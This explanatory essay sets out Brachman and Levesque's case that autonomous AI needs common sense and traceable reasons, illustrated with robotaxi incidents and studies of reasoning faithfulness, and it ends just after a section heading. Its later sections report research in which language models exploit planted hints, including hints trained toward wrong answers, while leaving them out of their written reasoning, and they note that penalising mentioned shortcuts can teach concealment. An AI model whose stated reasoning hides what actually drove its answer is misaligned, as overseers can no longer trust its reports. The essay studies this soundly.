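# Ronald Brachman's argument that trustworthy autonomous AI requires common sense and explainable reasons

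## Brachman's argument and where it came from

Ronald Brachman is a computer scientist who helped found knowledge representation, the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) that studies how to store knowledge in a form that a program can reason with. He argues that nobody should give an AI system autonomy in the open world unless it has common sense. An autonomous system, such as a driverless car, decides and acts without a person overseeing each action. Brachman developed the argument with Hector Levesque, professor emeritus of computer science at the University of Toronto. In *Machines like Us* (2022), they add that a trustworthy autonomous system must have reasons for what it does and be able to accept advice. They hold that both requirements ultimately depend on common sense.

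### Brachman's work and his partnership with Levesque

Brachman became known for KL-ONE, a knowledge representation system that he and James Schmolze described in a 1985 overview. Earlier programs had often stored knowledge as semantic networks, diagrams in which nodes stand for things and links for the relations between them. These links were ambiguous. One from "elephant" to "grey" could mean that every elephant is grey, that elephants usually are, or that one particular elephant is. KL-ONE arranged general ideas, or concepts, in a hierarchy, with each concept inheriting the properties of those above it. It also had a classifier, a program that uses a concept's definition to work out where it belongs in the hierarchy. If "parent" is defined as a person with a child and "mother" as a woman with a child, such a classifier places "mother" under "parent" even though nobody has entered that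 fact. In a review of *Machines Like Us*, the AI researcher Henry Kautz (2023) credits Brachman with showing that semantic networks could be viewed as an object-oriented version of first-order logic, the standard formal language for statements about things and their relations.

Brachman then spent much of his career running research, according to Schmidt Sciences' profile *Ron Brachman*. He held leadership posts at AT&T Bell Laboratories and elsewhere, and from 2002 to 2005 he directed the Information Processing Technology Office of DARPA, the US military's agency for advanced research. He was later chief scientist of Yahoo and head of its laboratories, and from 2016 to 2023 he directed the Jacobs Technion-Cornell Institute at Cornell Tech in New York. He is now a Distinguished Visiting Scientist at Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic funder of research, where he advises on scientific programmes.

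Brachman and Levesque began working together in the early 1980s. Levesque's own research turned to logical methods for reasoning about beliefs and plans. In 2012, with Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern, he introduced Winograd schemas, sentences whose ambiguity a reader can resolve only with commonsense knowledge. Levesque also raised the worry about autonomy on his own before the joint book. The publisher's summary of Levesque (2017), *Common sense, the Turing test, and the quest for real AI*, ends with a warning against letting systems that lack common sense make decisions that call for it.

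### From unmanageable software to unsupervised machines

In 2002, Brachman was already asking for most of what he now asks of a trustworthy machine, but for a different reason. That year he and his deputy at DARPA, Zachary Lemnios, announced a research programme on "cognitive systems". They wrote in *DARPA's New Cognitive Systems Vision* (2002) that such a system should learn from advice as well as from experience, be able to explain what it was doing and why, and respond to surprise as robustly as natural systems do.

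Brachman and Lemnios were troubled by complexity. Fast processors and cheap memory had led engineers to build systems so large that people could barely understand, use or maintain them, and each added component was another possible entry point for intruders and source of faults. In a speech to a DARPA conference in Anaheim the same year, Brachman described how people watch a PC do something odd and wish they could ask it what it was doing, or teach it not to make the same mistake again. Autonomy was only an aspiration, and the two men wanted to start with assistants that would work beside a person for years, such as an artificial aide to an executive or a battlefield commander.

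They also proposed a different remedy, which was to have systems cope with the unforeseen through reflection. The article never mentions common sense. Reflection is a system's ability to observe its own reasoning, notice that it is getting nowhere and try another way.

DARPA built some of this through its flagship programme, the Personalized Assistant that Learns, which set out to make an office assistant that would improve on the job. One strand of the work led to Apple's Siri. *Integrated Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Brachman, Gunning and Burke, 2020), written for *AI Magazine*'s collection on DARPA's influence, describes the annual tests that decided whether the work continued. The teams had to show how much their assistant's performance improved after a week of learning. A chart of the programme's aims lists taking advice as something the assistant should do.

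By 2020 Brachman's attention had shifted from bulky software to narrow AI. The same article describes specialised systems as fragile, with surprisingly hard limits beyond which they fail catastrophically, whereas a more general intelligence would get worse gradually. A chess program has no idea that it is playing chess, or that chess is a game, and nobody can coach it to do a different kind of task. Brachman and his co-authors attribute this weakness to poor integration. They argue that perception, knowledge, reasoning and learning have to interact, and that without this even a store of every fact known to humanity would not amount to intelligence.

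*Toward a New Science of Common Sense* (Brachman and Levesque, 2021), a paper for the 2022 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, made common sense the missing ingredient. It states the position in its present form, that no system claimed to be autonomous should go into use without common sense. In May 2022, when the book came out, Brachman and Levesque took the argument to a general audience in a Daily Beast essay, *We Can’t Trust AI Until It Learns Some Common Sense*, using self-driving cars as the example.

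Brachman later applied the rule to any system that runs without direct human oversight and could do harm, including financial harm and misunderstandings as well as physical injury. He said this in TechTarget's *How common is commonsense AI?*, an interview from after the release of ChatGPT. In the joint interview in TechTarget's *The need for common sense in AI systems*, which took place after the robotaxi company Cruise had recalled its fleet over an accident in San Francisco, he said he expected companies to release autonomous systems without common sense anyway and the public to see the consequences.

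Brachman made the case again in a 2024 lecture for Northeastern University's Institute for Experiential AI. Acharya (2024), a doctoral student who wrote up the lecture, says one of its strongest ideas is that trustworthy autonomous systems need reasons for what they do. Brachman was less categorical about technology by then. In written answers to the audience, published as the Institute for Experiential AI's *Giving AI Some Common Sense* (2024), he granted that ChatGPT already showed commonsense reasoning in certain limited ways. He thought it conceivable that a system made only of neural networks could one day behave sensibly overall, though he expected current designs to need additions.

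### Expertise, brittleness and common sense

Brachman and Levesque attribute AI's biggest successes to expertise, meaning great skill at a narrow task such as playing Go, recognising faces or diagnosing infections. A system that has only expertise tends to fail badly on problems just outside its expert range. In their 2022 conference paper, they describe this brittleness as a failure to produce reasonable results, or often any results, on such problems.

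Engineers encountered brittleness in the 1980s in expert systems, which applied rules gathered by interviewing specialists. The specialists left out what seemed too obvious to mention, such as that a person who dies stays dead, and the programs failed in cases that depended on it. Modern systems learn from examples instead, but Brachman and Levesque find them brittle too, because they are limited by the examples they were trained on. Brachman is more concerned with the kind of errors these systems make than with how often they make them. He told TechTarget that anyone who knows a person's competence can roughly predict what that person will do in a given situation. A trained network's next mistake, however, could be anything. His example was an early version of ChatGPT, which would not state the gender of the first female US president on the grounds that it could not predict who she would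 be.

Brachman and Levesque contrast expertise with common sense, which they define as the ability to use ordinary, everyday, experiential knowledge effectively to achieve ordinary, practical goals. When people tell someone to use a little common sense, they want what that person already knows to affect what they do next, so a stock of facts is not enough. The Cyc project, begun in about 1984, has collected millions of everyday facts and rules, and by 2019 it had over 1,100 modules for drawing conclusions from them. Brachman and Levesque value the work but deny that Cyc has common sense. They liken such programs to calculators for facts, because a person picks the question, decides which facts matter and uses the answer, while the program has no goals or history of its own that the answer could serve.

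Common sense is also quick. Most of daily life is routine, and the authors think people use common sense when something unusual interrupts the routine. They draw on past experience to find a plausible explanation or a next step, and turn to slower, methodical analysis only if that fails. Common sense therefore does not fit neatly into either of the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's two categories, fast intuition ("System 1") and slow deliberation ("System 2").

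Brachman and Levesque make an exception for closed worlds. In a passage from their book quoted in TechTalks' *How to solve AI's "common sense" problem* (2022), they write that common sense adds nothing to a system that only ever encounters chessboards and only has to win. The rules of chess determine every possible position and legal move, so expertise can cover everything such a system will encounter. But if the system also has to deal with what happens in the room around the game, the opponent may faint or a child may run off with a bishop, and the rules of chess don't cover what to do then.

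### The knowledge representation hypothesis

To explain how a machine could have common sense, Brachman returns to the knowledge representation hypothesis, the idea on which he built his career. It holds that symbolic structures inside a machine can produce intelligent behaviour if people can read the structures as statements about the world and the structures cause what the system does.

Suppose a delivery van's software contains an entry that amounts to "the Mill Street bridge is closed". An engineer can read the entry as a true or false claim about a bridge. The entry also helps cause the van's behaviour if deleting it would send the van over the bridge and restoring it would send the van round. This makes it different from a programmer's comment in the code, which is readable but has no effect when the program runs, and from a single number inside a neural network, which may have a large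 effect but which nobody can read as a statement.

The hypothesis leads to a design whose readable structures have two parts. A world model records the current situation, such as this bridge, this van, and the time of day. A conceptual model holds the general ideas that the system uses to classify and reason about those items, such as what bridges are for and what closing one prevents. Its role is much like that of the concept hierarchy in KL-ONE. As Kautz explains, the hypothesis requires symbols that stand for things and relations, rules for combining them into expressions that describe states of affairs, and mechanical rules for working on those expressions. It does not require formal logic, since the expressions could be graphs and the rules could use probabilities.

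The authors see no alternative to their approach for giving AI common sense; Kautz quotes their verdict as "so far, none". But Brachman stressed to TechTalks that this is a hypothesis that future work could disprove. He did not claim to know whether engineers should write the knowledge in beforehand or have the system learn it. He would leave low-level perception, such as making sense of pixels, to machine learning.

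### The argument in five steps

Set out as premises and a conclusion, the argument runs as follows.

1. **The open world constantly produces events that nobody foresaw.** Brachman points out that people driving to work see something almost every day that they have never seen before. He credits Levesque with the example of a squirrel at the roadside holding a thimble, which a driver would at once recognise as harmless. Levesque's own way of putting it, in the joint interview, is that nobody can know in advance what will happen and write it in a manual for the machine.
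2. **Only common sense handles such events acceptably.** Expertise that comes from sampling the past gives out when something new turns up, as when a traffic light sticks on red, and careful analysis is too slow to be the first response.
3. **Trust also requires reasons and advice-taking.** People must be able to count on the system having grounds for what it does, and they must be able to change its behaviour by telling it something.
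4. **Having reasons and taking advice both depend on common sense.**
5. **So nobody should give autonomy to a system that lacks common sense.**

Two separate arguments lead to the conclusion. One combines the first two premises with the assumption that a system must cope acceptably with the unforeseen before anyone lets it act alone. The other combines the third and fourth premises with the assumption that autonomy requires trust. A critic who wants to reject the conclusion has to find a fault in both arguments.

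The fourth premise is the least obvious. In the conference paper, Brachman and Levesque support it with the example of self-driving cars, which they say cannot give drivers reasons for their behaviour or be corrected by drivers' advice. They attribute these failings largely to a lack of common sense. They do not derive the link in that paper, but they list the relation of common sense to autonomy, explanation and advice-taking among the subjects that their proposed new science should study.

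The knowledge representation hypothesis suggests how the connection might work. If the van takes the long way round because its world model contains the entry about the bridge, then that entry is its reason, and the van can change that entry when someone reports that the bridge has reopened. Levesque's remarks to TechTarget fit this account. In Levesque's view, the right principles have to guide what a system does, and knowing them and reciting them when asked is not enough.

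In his 2024 answers, Brachman argued that a system can adopt advice only if it can isolate the beliefs that the advice concerns, and he found it hard to see how current neural networks would do that. He added that this ability was perhaps not directly a part of common sense. On that reading, common sense and advice-taking both depend on beliefs that the system can single out and revise. Everyday advice also leaves most things unsaid. One of Brachman's examples is a warning that there is something quirky about the light at a certain intersection. A driver with no everyday knowledge of traffic lights could not use that warning.

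## Common sense as the means of handling the unexpected

The claim that only common sense can handle unforeseen events acceptably depends on an account of what people do when a routine breaks down. Brachman and Levesque give such an account, along with a design for a program that would do much the same.

### From routine to surprise

In their account, common sense takes over when something interrupts a routine such as a commuter's drive to work, and people turn to slower analysis only if common sense is not enough. Brachman told TechTalks that the driver takes a quick look, remembers a situation that was close enough, adapts the memory and carries on. Common sense also lets people stop themselves when they realise they are about to do something absurd.

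In their book, Brachman and his coauthor call common sense a "shallow cognitive phenomenon" and exclude anything that takes much mental effort. Brachman told TechTarget that it belongs on a continuum between Kahneman's two systems. He credited the idea to the psychologist Kenneth Hammond, who called this middle ground "quasi-rationality", part intuition and part analysis. The commuter remembers a similar situation mostly by intuition, then uses a little analysis to check that the memory fits.

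As well as knowledge, a program that worked this way would need the ability to detect that something was out of the ordinary, find the few stored facts that mattered, and switch to slower analysis at the right moment. Brachman and Levesque think earlier AI research neglected these matters of timing and selection.

### Why a store of facts is not enough

Brachman and Levesque call programs such as Cyc "fact calculators" because of that neglect. Their example is a 2019 article by Douglas Lenat, who led the Cyc project. Lenat chose the questions, which were about *Romeo and Juliet*, and the answers didn't affect what the program did next. Brachman and Levesque give more credit to Marvin Minsky's frames, packages of expectations about a typical scene, because a program can use a frame to decide what to examine next. But frames alone don't determine when the program should try a different frame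 or give up.

Their own design divides knowledge between a conceptual model and a world model. In an example from Kautz's review, the conceptual model holds the general idea of a birthday party, including the usual games, cake and song, and a default assumption that the party falls on or near the birthday. The world model holds particular facts, such as that Sarah had her party a month late. A program can use the default to guess the date of a party it has no information about, but for Sarah's party it uses the known fact instead. The design is built on a very general inventory of what exists: physical things, non-physical things such as numbers and beliefs, points in time, and events that change the properties of things.

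Two kinds of procedure use this knowledge. One builds an interpretation from observations, and the other works from a goal down to a plan. In this design, a surprise is an observation that contradicts an expectation based on the conceptual model.

### The light that stays red

In the book's main example, a driver on the way to a shop stops at a red light, expecting it to change, but after five minutes it is still red. Everyday knowledge about machines suggests that the light is broken, in which case more waiting is pointless. The driver can make a U-turn, go down a block and cross at the next junction.

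Now suppose that the driver hears a marching band and the date is 4 July, US Independence Day. The best explanation is that the city has closed the street for a parade. Crossing one block down may not work, because the parade may be there too, so the driver needs a route that avoids it. If there isn't one, a similar shop on this side of the parade will do. A program can find that last option only if it has a record of why it was going to the shop.

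Kautz finds such examples thought-provoking but considers the reasoning procedures inadequate. Any odd event has an unlimited number of possible explanations, and Kautz thinks a program needs to use probabilities as a general way to choose the most likely one. Default rules would need a separate tie-breaker for every pair of explanations in every set of circumstances. Ten explanations form 45 pairs, and twenty yes-or-no clues, such as whether it is a holiday or whether other drivers are turning round, form about a million combinations. Covering every case would therefore take roughly 47 million tie-breakers. If each clue depends only on which explanation is true, a program that uses probabilities needs ten starting probabilities and 200 more to link clues to explanations.

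The table shows how this works at the stuck light. All the starting figures are invented.

| Explanation | Probability before hearing a band | Chance of hearing a band if the explanation is true | Product | Probability after hearing a band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broken light | 0.70 | 0.01 | 0.0070 | 14% |
| Parade | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.0400 | 81% |
| Anything else | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.0025 | 5% |

The final column is each product divided by the sum of all three, 0.0495. The parade goes from the least likely explanation to the most likely, without anyone having to write a rule about bands and traffic lights. To account for the date, parades would get a higher starting probability on 4 July.

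Kautz's objection doesn't refute the knowledge representation hypothesis. Kautz considers Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of how the probability of one fact depends on others, a perfectly good form of knowledge representation, so the probabilities could be attached to the same readable symbols. Common sense also only has to produce a plausible explanation, and sometimes the driver doesn't need to choose one, since a route that avoids the parade also avoids the broken light. But a program still has to think of parades and leave out thousands of irrelevant possibilities. Brachman and Levesque list the problem of focusing on relevant knowledge among those their new science has yet to solve.

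### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, hundreds of driverless cars faced a situation similar to the stuck-light example. A substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across the city.

Waymo's robotaxis already had a suitable rule. According to the company's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), they treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the software sometimes sent a remote worker a confirmation request first, a precaution from the company's early days, and the car waited for the answer.

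According to the timeline Waymo (2026) gave California's utilities regulator, lights began failing at noon, and the cars had no notable trouble for some hours. At about 5 pm, requests rose far above normal and replies slowed. Waymo suspended its ride service at about 5:55 pm. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 of its cars spent time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that met the regulator's definition of being unable to proceed without outside help. More than 96% of these stops ended with the car driving on by itself, and some had other causes, such as congestion.

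SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports that people had to retrieve stopped Waymo cars manually at least 63 times. According to the city, the cars also delayed one ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. At a hearing in March 2026, the head of the city's emergency department said it had called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and that one employee had spent 53 minutes on hold. Waymo has about 70 remote assistants, in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines, according to The Voice of San Francisco.

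Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not seem to have failed and called the episode an "operational management failure". That is fair as far as the cause goes, since the lights had been failing for five hours before the backlog built up. But the cars also kept asking and waiting after that routine had stopped working, which is the kind of situation Brachman and Levesque's common-sense mechanism is meant to handle. A human driver who had to phone a supervisor before crossing, with the whole district dark and nobody answering, would soon guess that everyone else was phoning too, and would either cross carefully or pull over.

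Waymo's repair, however, did not give the cars common sense. The company now gets an alert when requests about dead signals suddenly increase, and it can mark a whole region as blacked out. A Waymo director told the city's supervisors that cars in a marked region no longer need to ask about dark lights, according to ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026). The change in effect adds another entry to the manual that Levesque says nobody can finish. It should help in the next blackout, but it does nothing for floods. Campbell's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) reports that in November 2026 several Waymo cars caused traffic jams in San Francisco because they could not get through flooded streets, and the company paused its service.

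Construction zones give Brachman better evidence because the failures there continued after attempts to fix them. Waymo recalled 3,900 cars over the problem, according to The Next Web's *Robotaxis are scaling faster than they can fix the problems*. California barred the company's cars from freeways starting 11 November 2026, after three of them drove into an active construction closure, though nobody was hurt. Paoletto (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that the state cited "recurring incursions" despite corrective measures.

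In the blackout and the flood, Waymo's staff supplied the common sense by taking the cars off the road. The company's record therefore reflects the combined performance of the cars and staff, and does not show how the cars would perform without human oversight, which is the situation Brachman's rule addresses.

### The Cruise accident

A Cruise robotaxi made the opposite mistake in the accident that led to the company's recall. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the robotaxi's path. The robotaxi hit her too and stopped, then tried to pull over with her underneath and dragged her about 20 feet. According to Cruise's recall notice, the software had mistaken the collision for a side impact and so tried to move out of traffic. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) name the accident in *Rise of the machines* as one of two crashes that were enough to shut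 down driverless programmes.

The Waymo cars should have moved instead of waiting, but staying put was the right choice for the Cruise car, which moved. Engineers can't handle surprises by choosing one fallback, because whether it is safe to stop or pull over depends on what has just happened. Everyday knowledge would have helped the Cruise car, because a person who was in front of the bumper a moment ago and has disappeared from view may well be under the car. Better sensors might also have helped, and the accident doesn't show which the car needed more.

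### Everyday reasoning in language models

Language models have changed the debate over whether machines can acquire commonsense knowledge. Levesque's Winograd schemas were once a serious obstacle for programs. A well-known example is "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big." A reader knows that "it" refers to the trophy, and would refer to the suitcase if "big" were changed to "small." At a contest in 2016, the best program got 58% right, when guessing would get about 50%. By 2019, language models with extra training on similar sentences were scoring above 90%.

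Brachman acknowledged such progress in his 2024 answers to the Institute for Experiential AI. He wrote that some systems had done "modestly well" on tests such as CommonsenseQA and BIG-bench, but he called their abilities piecemeal. For him, common sense meant sensible behaviour overall, which required a system to combine many small pieces of knowledge to serve its goals and to have a good grasp of causes and effects. He therefore expected neural networks to need additions. By this standard, even a perfect test score would not be enough to show common sense, because the person who sets the test chooses the problem, as Lenat did for Cyc.

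*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) comes closer to everyday judgement. Jang had Anthropic's language model Claude Sonnet 4.6 read companies' descriptions of crashes and judge, with written guidance, whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. Jang then made controlled changes to 50 of the descriptions. Adding something important, such as an injury or the arrival of police, made the model rate the crash as more reportable in 94–100% of cases. Changes that should not have mattered, such as a different company name, left the rating unchanged in only 82% of cases.

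The companies' wording also affected the model's answers. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact showed that the driverless car had struck the other party. The model identified only seven of these, although it was instructed to use only the points of contact.

These results fit Brachman's distinction between having everyday knowledge and using it well. The model nearly always responded to relevant information but was worse at ignoring irrelevant information. However, this was only one task, and stronger models were available by the time Jang published. People don't always agree on such questions either. When Teoh and colleagues judged similar reports themselves, they needed a two-out-of-three vote, then discussion for the remaining cases. In line with Brachman's forecast, many of today's AI agents add tools, search and stored notes to a language model, though few have anything like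 his world model.

### Safety records as a reason for trust

A critic could instead ask whether self-driving cars crash less often than human drivers. Most passengers trust lifts without knowing how they work, because lifts have a good safety record.

Waymo's record is good too. The peer-reviewed *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano et al., 2025) covered 56.7 million miles without a driver. According to Human Progress, Waymo's cars had 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections than human drivers would have had, and 92% fewer crashes involving pedestrians.

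The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which insurers fund, independently reached a similar conclusion. Driverless operators had to report even trivial scrapes, which human drivers seldom do, so the institute's Teoh and colleagues read the reports and counted only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo's rate of such crashes was 68% lower than that of human drivers in the same areas and years. Streetsblog USA (2026) reports that the advantage varied by city, from 76% in Phoenix to 35% in San Francisco. Lewinsky, in *Waymo Robotaxis Crash 68% Less Than Humans. Just Not in Texas*, describes Austin as the exception.

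Jang, who looked at all driverless operators, found that single-vehicle crashes made up a smaller share of driverless cars' crashes than of human drivers' crashes. The driverless share was between about a fifth and just over half of the human share. If driverless cars were prone to senseless mistakes, one would expect them to have many single-vehicle crashes, such as hitting walls and poles.

These studies make it hard to maintain that only common sense can handle city streets acceptably, if "acceptably" means with fewer crashes than people have. It is harder to answer Brachman's worry about the kind of mistakes a machine makes with crash rates. A car that blocks an ambulance for 40 minutes has not crashed, so the blackout barely shows up in these statistics. Crashes per mile are also a poor measure of failures that affect a whole fleet at once, such as cars all getting stuck waiting for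 the same switchboard, a problem a city's human drivers don't share.

AI safety researchers study this problem as robustness to distribution shift, a system's ability to keep working when conditions differ from those in which it was trained and tested. Brittleness is the lack of this ability. A robust system must detect unfamiliar conditions and respond acceptably. Common sense is one proposed way to do both. Engineers can also train the system on more varied examples, simulate rare events, keep it out of conditions it can't handle, or have it request human help. The blackout exposed a weakness in relying on human help, since one event can leave hundreds of cars needing it at once.

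A safety record can't establish how well a system will perform after such a shift. Waymo's cars did not carry passengers on freeways without a driver in the years that Teoh and colleagues studied, so the 68% figure doesn't cover the roads from which California has now barred them. Even on familiar roads, the record is weak evidence about very rare events. According to EVwire, the fleet had driven more than 220 million miles by March 2026 and was adding over 4 million a week. If some type of accident had never happened in 220 million miles, it could still happen as often as about once in 73 million miles, by a standard calculation at 95% confidence. The fleet now drives that far in about 18 weeks. The calculation also assumes that future miles will be like past ones, which may not be true in a flood or a new city.

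## Acting for reasons and being able to explain them

People who know why a system acts can predict its behaviour even in conditions that its safety record does not cover. If they know that a car avoids a street because it believes the street is flooded, they can work out what it will do at a flood it has never encountered. Brachman and Levesque also connect reasons with responsibility, writing in their conference paper that autonomous systems "need to be responsible for their actions".

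### Reasons and after-the-fact explanations

Here, a reason is a belief, goal or principle that helped to produce an action. An after-the-fact explanation is an account that a person or program constructs once the action is over. It may be right, but it can also be plausible and wrong. Levesque makes this distinction when he says that reciting principles is not enough. He told TechTarget that people want systems "built to have reasons for what they do", and that such systems did not yet exist. TechTarget calls the usual practice "reactive explainability", in which people look for a plausible account after something unexpected happens.

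In *Explaining Explaining*, Nirenburg, McShane and colleagues argue that much explainable AI research produces rationales for a system's output without finding out how the system arrived at it. Suppose a car brakes hard on an empty road and its software reports that it saw a pedestrian. If a shadow on the camera triggered the brakes and a separate program produced the report, engineers who trust the report will look for the wrong fault.

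A tester can check this requirement by changing the belief that the system cites and leaving everything else alone. The action should then change in the way one would predict from the new belief. Because some systems react to any disturbance, the test also needs a control, in which the tester rewords the belief without changing its meaning and the action should stay the same. *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* (2026) applies this design to language models. The researchers change one intermediate value in a problem, use a program to calculate what the answer should now be, and check whether the model's answer matches. Their control is a placebo edit that leaves the problem's meaning intact.

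A tester who removes a belief to see whether an action changes can miss a reason when the system has another sufficient one. If a car avoids a bridge because it believes the bridge is closed and also believes the approach road is flooded, and either belief would be enough, removing one won't change the route, even though both were reasons. To test one belief, the tester has to remove the other first.

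### A detour with a traceable reason

A symbolic system of the kind Brachman and Levesque propose can pass this test by design. Here is a trace for a car that has to cross a river, along with the effect of changing each entry.

| Part of the trace | Entry | Effect of a change |
|---|---|---|
| Belief | The Mill Street bridge is closed | If the entry reads "open", the car takes Mill Street |
| Rule | No route may use a closed bridge | Without the rule, the car drives up to the closure |
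| Goal | Reach a pharmacy across the river | With a pharmacy on this side as the goal, the car crosses no bridge |
| Action | Take the next bridge, four minutes further | |

The planner works out the route from these entries, so the record of its steps also explains the route. This is the practical appeal of the knowledge representation hypothesis. An entry may be false, for example because a camera misread a sign, but the record still shows why the car turned, and an investigator can use it to trace the error to the camera.

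Nirenburg and colleagues built a demonstration along these lines, in which a simulated drone and ground vehicle look for a man's lost keys. The ground vehicle's plan lists the information it needs before it starts. The vehicle already has the type of object, but not what the keys look like or where the man last saw them, so it asks him about each in turn. On-screen panels show this reasoning as it happens, but not how the robots move or search a space, which the designers left to other methods. The designers think nobody needs a robot to explain how it keeps its balance. Separating motor skills from decisions is harder for a car, since a swerve is both.

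### The s(CASP) proposal

Tudor, Zeng and colleagues (2025) present a more developed symbolic proposal in *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning*. Their system, s(CASP), is a logic-programming tool that starts from a question and works backwards through its rules to the facts that would support an answer. These steps form a proof, which the system can turn into ordinary English. If it can't prove a claim, the user can ask it to prove the opposite and see why the first proof failed. Its rules allow exceptions, so it can conclude that a bird flies, then withdraw that conclusion when given the fact that the bird is a penguin.

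Tudor and colleagues measure s(CASP) against 16 requirements for trustworthy AI that Douglas Lenat, of the Cyc project, and the AI researcher Gary Marcus published in 2023. The first is explanation. Several others are kinds of inference, such as deduction, analogy and finding the likeliest cause of an observation. The rest include revising beliefs, giving arguments for and against a conclusion, keeping track of context, following explicit ethical principles, answering quickly and knowing a great deal. Tudor and colleagues add detecting contradictions and reasoning about several possible worlds.

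They judge that s(CASP) fully meets 17 of the 18 and partly meets the other, analogy. They give Cyc seven full marks and deep learning four. The designers are assessing their own system, and they draw on earlier applications rather than a new experiment. Their scores are also generous, since s(CASP) gets full marks for speed and breadth of knowledge even though the paper's conclusion lists faster execution and a large store of commonsense knowledge as work still to do.

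s(CASP) has practical uses. A Finnish company's guide to prescribing clozapine, an antipsychotic drug, runs on it and has European certification as a medical device. In a simulated home, a version of s(CASP) plans household tasks, often with less than a second of reasoning. But these settings are closed or simplified, and nobody has shown that s(CASP) works on a city street. Chatbots built on s(CASP) also rely on a language model to translate between English and logic, so if the translation is wrong, the user gets a valid proof of a different claim.

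### Written reasoning in language models

Many language models now write intermediate reasoning before they answer. People can read this text as statements about the world, but the knowledge representation hypothesis also requires that the statements cause the model's behavior. Researchers call written reasoning faithful when it reflects the process that produced the answer.

In an early Anthropic study, *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint to the answer, such as a professor's opinion or an answer hidden in the question's metadata. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had evidently influenced it, so a faithful account would mention it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint in 25% of such cases and DeepSeek R1's in 39%. The researchers also trained a model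 in six environments that rewarded it for following hints to wrong answers. It learned to exploit the hints more than 99% of the time, but in five of the six environments it mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

Those models are old now, and planted hints are an artificial situation. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for contradictions on ordinary questions without hints. Models trained to reason at length were generally more faithful than others, though still not entirely faithful. *Lie to Me* (2026), reviewing earlier experiments that cut reasoning short or inserted mistakes, notes that faithfulness also varies with the task. This is to be expected, since a model may need the intermediate results it has written down in a long calculation but can often answer a familiar question without them.

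*Project Ariadne* (2026) reports a case of the second kind. The researchers forced an AI agent to accept a premise denying that people cause climate change, and its final answer was almost identical to the original. They conclude that the reasoning was an after-the-fact justification. But the inserted premise was false, and a sensible agent should not let one false sentence override everything else it has learned. The case shows that this premise did not control the answer, but the model's own premises may still sometimes do so.

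Training could also weaken the connection between a model's written reasoning and its behaviour. Suppose developers penalise a model whenever its reasoning mentions an improper shortcut. The model can avoid the penalty equally well by giving up the shortcut or by leaving it out of the text.

### Driving models that write before they steer

Some driving models now produce the kind of statement that Brachman and Levesque said self-driving cars could not give. Nvidia's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes a model that takes in camera images and the car's recent motion, writes a sentence linking a driving decision to its cause, and then plots the car's path for the next six seconds. Nvidia's researchers wanted the sentence to help control the path. They criticise earlier training data for explanations that give vague causes, such as "sunny weather", or mention events the driver could not yet have seen.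 The second error arose because the people or programs writing the explanations had watched the whole clip.

The model planned up to 12% more accurately in difficult cases than a version that only plotted paths. Further training that rewarded agreement between the reasoning and the action raised that agreement by 37%. But agreement doesn't show that the reasoning caused the action, because a model can score well by writing a sentence that fits the path it was going to take anyway.

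Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) ran the change-the-belief test on four driving models in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*. They kept the camera images fixed, edited the written reason and measured how far the planned path moved. One edit changed "nudge left" because of a truck on the right to "nudge right" because of a truck on the left. They subtracted the effect of paraphrasing the reason, then compared the remainder with the effect of blanking the cameras.

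In two of the models, AutoVLA and ORION, deleting the text or replacing it with filler had about five times the effect of changing its meaning. Alpamayo-1.5, a later Nvidia model, responded more to meaning, but its text still influenced its path much less than the camera images did. Reversing its stated decision moved the path by an average of 0.64 metres, compared with 3.28 metres when the cameras went blank.

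The researchers also checked whether unedited reasons matched the paths. In the 155 scenes where Alpamayo-1.5 generated text describing a move left or right, its path ended on that side only 71 times, about as often as chance would predict. This measure is rough, because a car that edges left on a road bending right may still end up to the right. AutoVLA's text matched its path in 187 of 202 scenes on one dataset, yet the path hardly depended on what the text meant. The text usually described what the car would do, but it was unlikely to be the reason the car did it.

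The design of the Alpamayo models helps explain these results. According to *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026), the part that plots the path uses the processed images and motion history as well as the written reason. The images can therefore still shape the path when the written reason does not. This may even be a good thing, because if someone inserts "the path is clear" while the cameras show a pedestrian, the car should brake.

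In *CausalDriveBench*, Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026) hid some of the models' inputs, which helps to separate the two causes. On a single scene, they replaced the models' reasoning with texts that called for conflicting manoeuvres. OpenREAD's path stayed the same whenever it had the images, as the backup explanation predicts. Alpamayo-1.5's path stayed the same whichever inputs they hid. Across 13 models, they also found almost no correlation between accuracy on questions about causes in a scene and accuracy in plotting paths (r = −0.1). A model can thus give good answers about why a car should slow down without using that knowledge to drive.

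*Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey of driving models, points out that long written reasoning is too slow for real-time driving. Developers therefore shorten it, and a faster model may keep the improvement in driving even if its reasoning no longer faithfully reflects how it makes decisions.

### Looking for reasons inside the network

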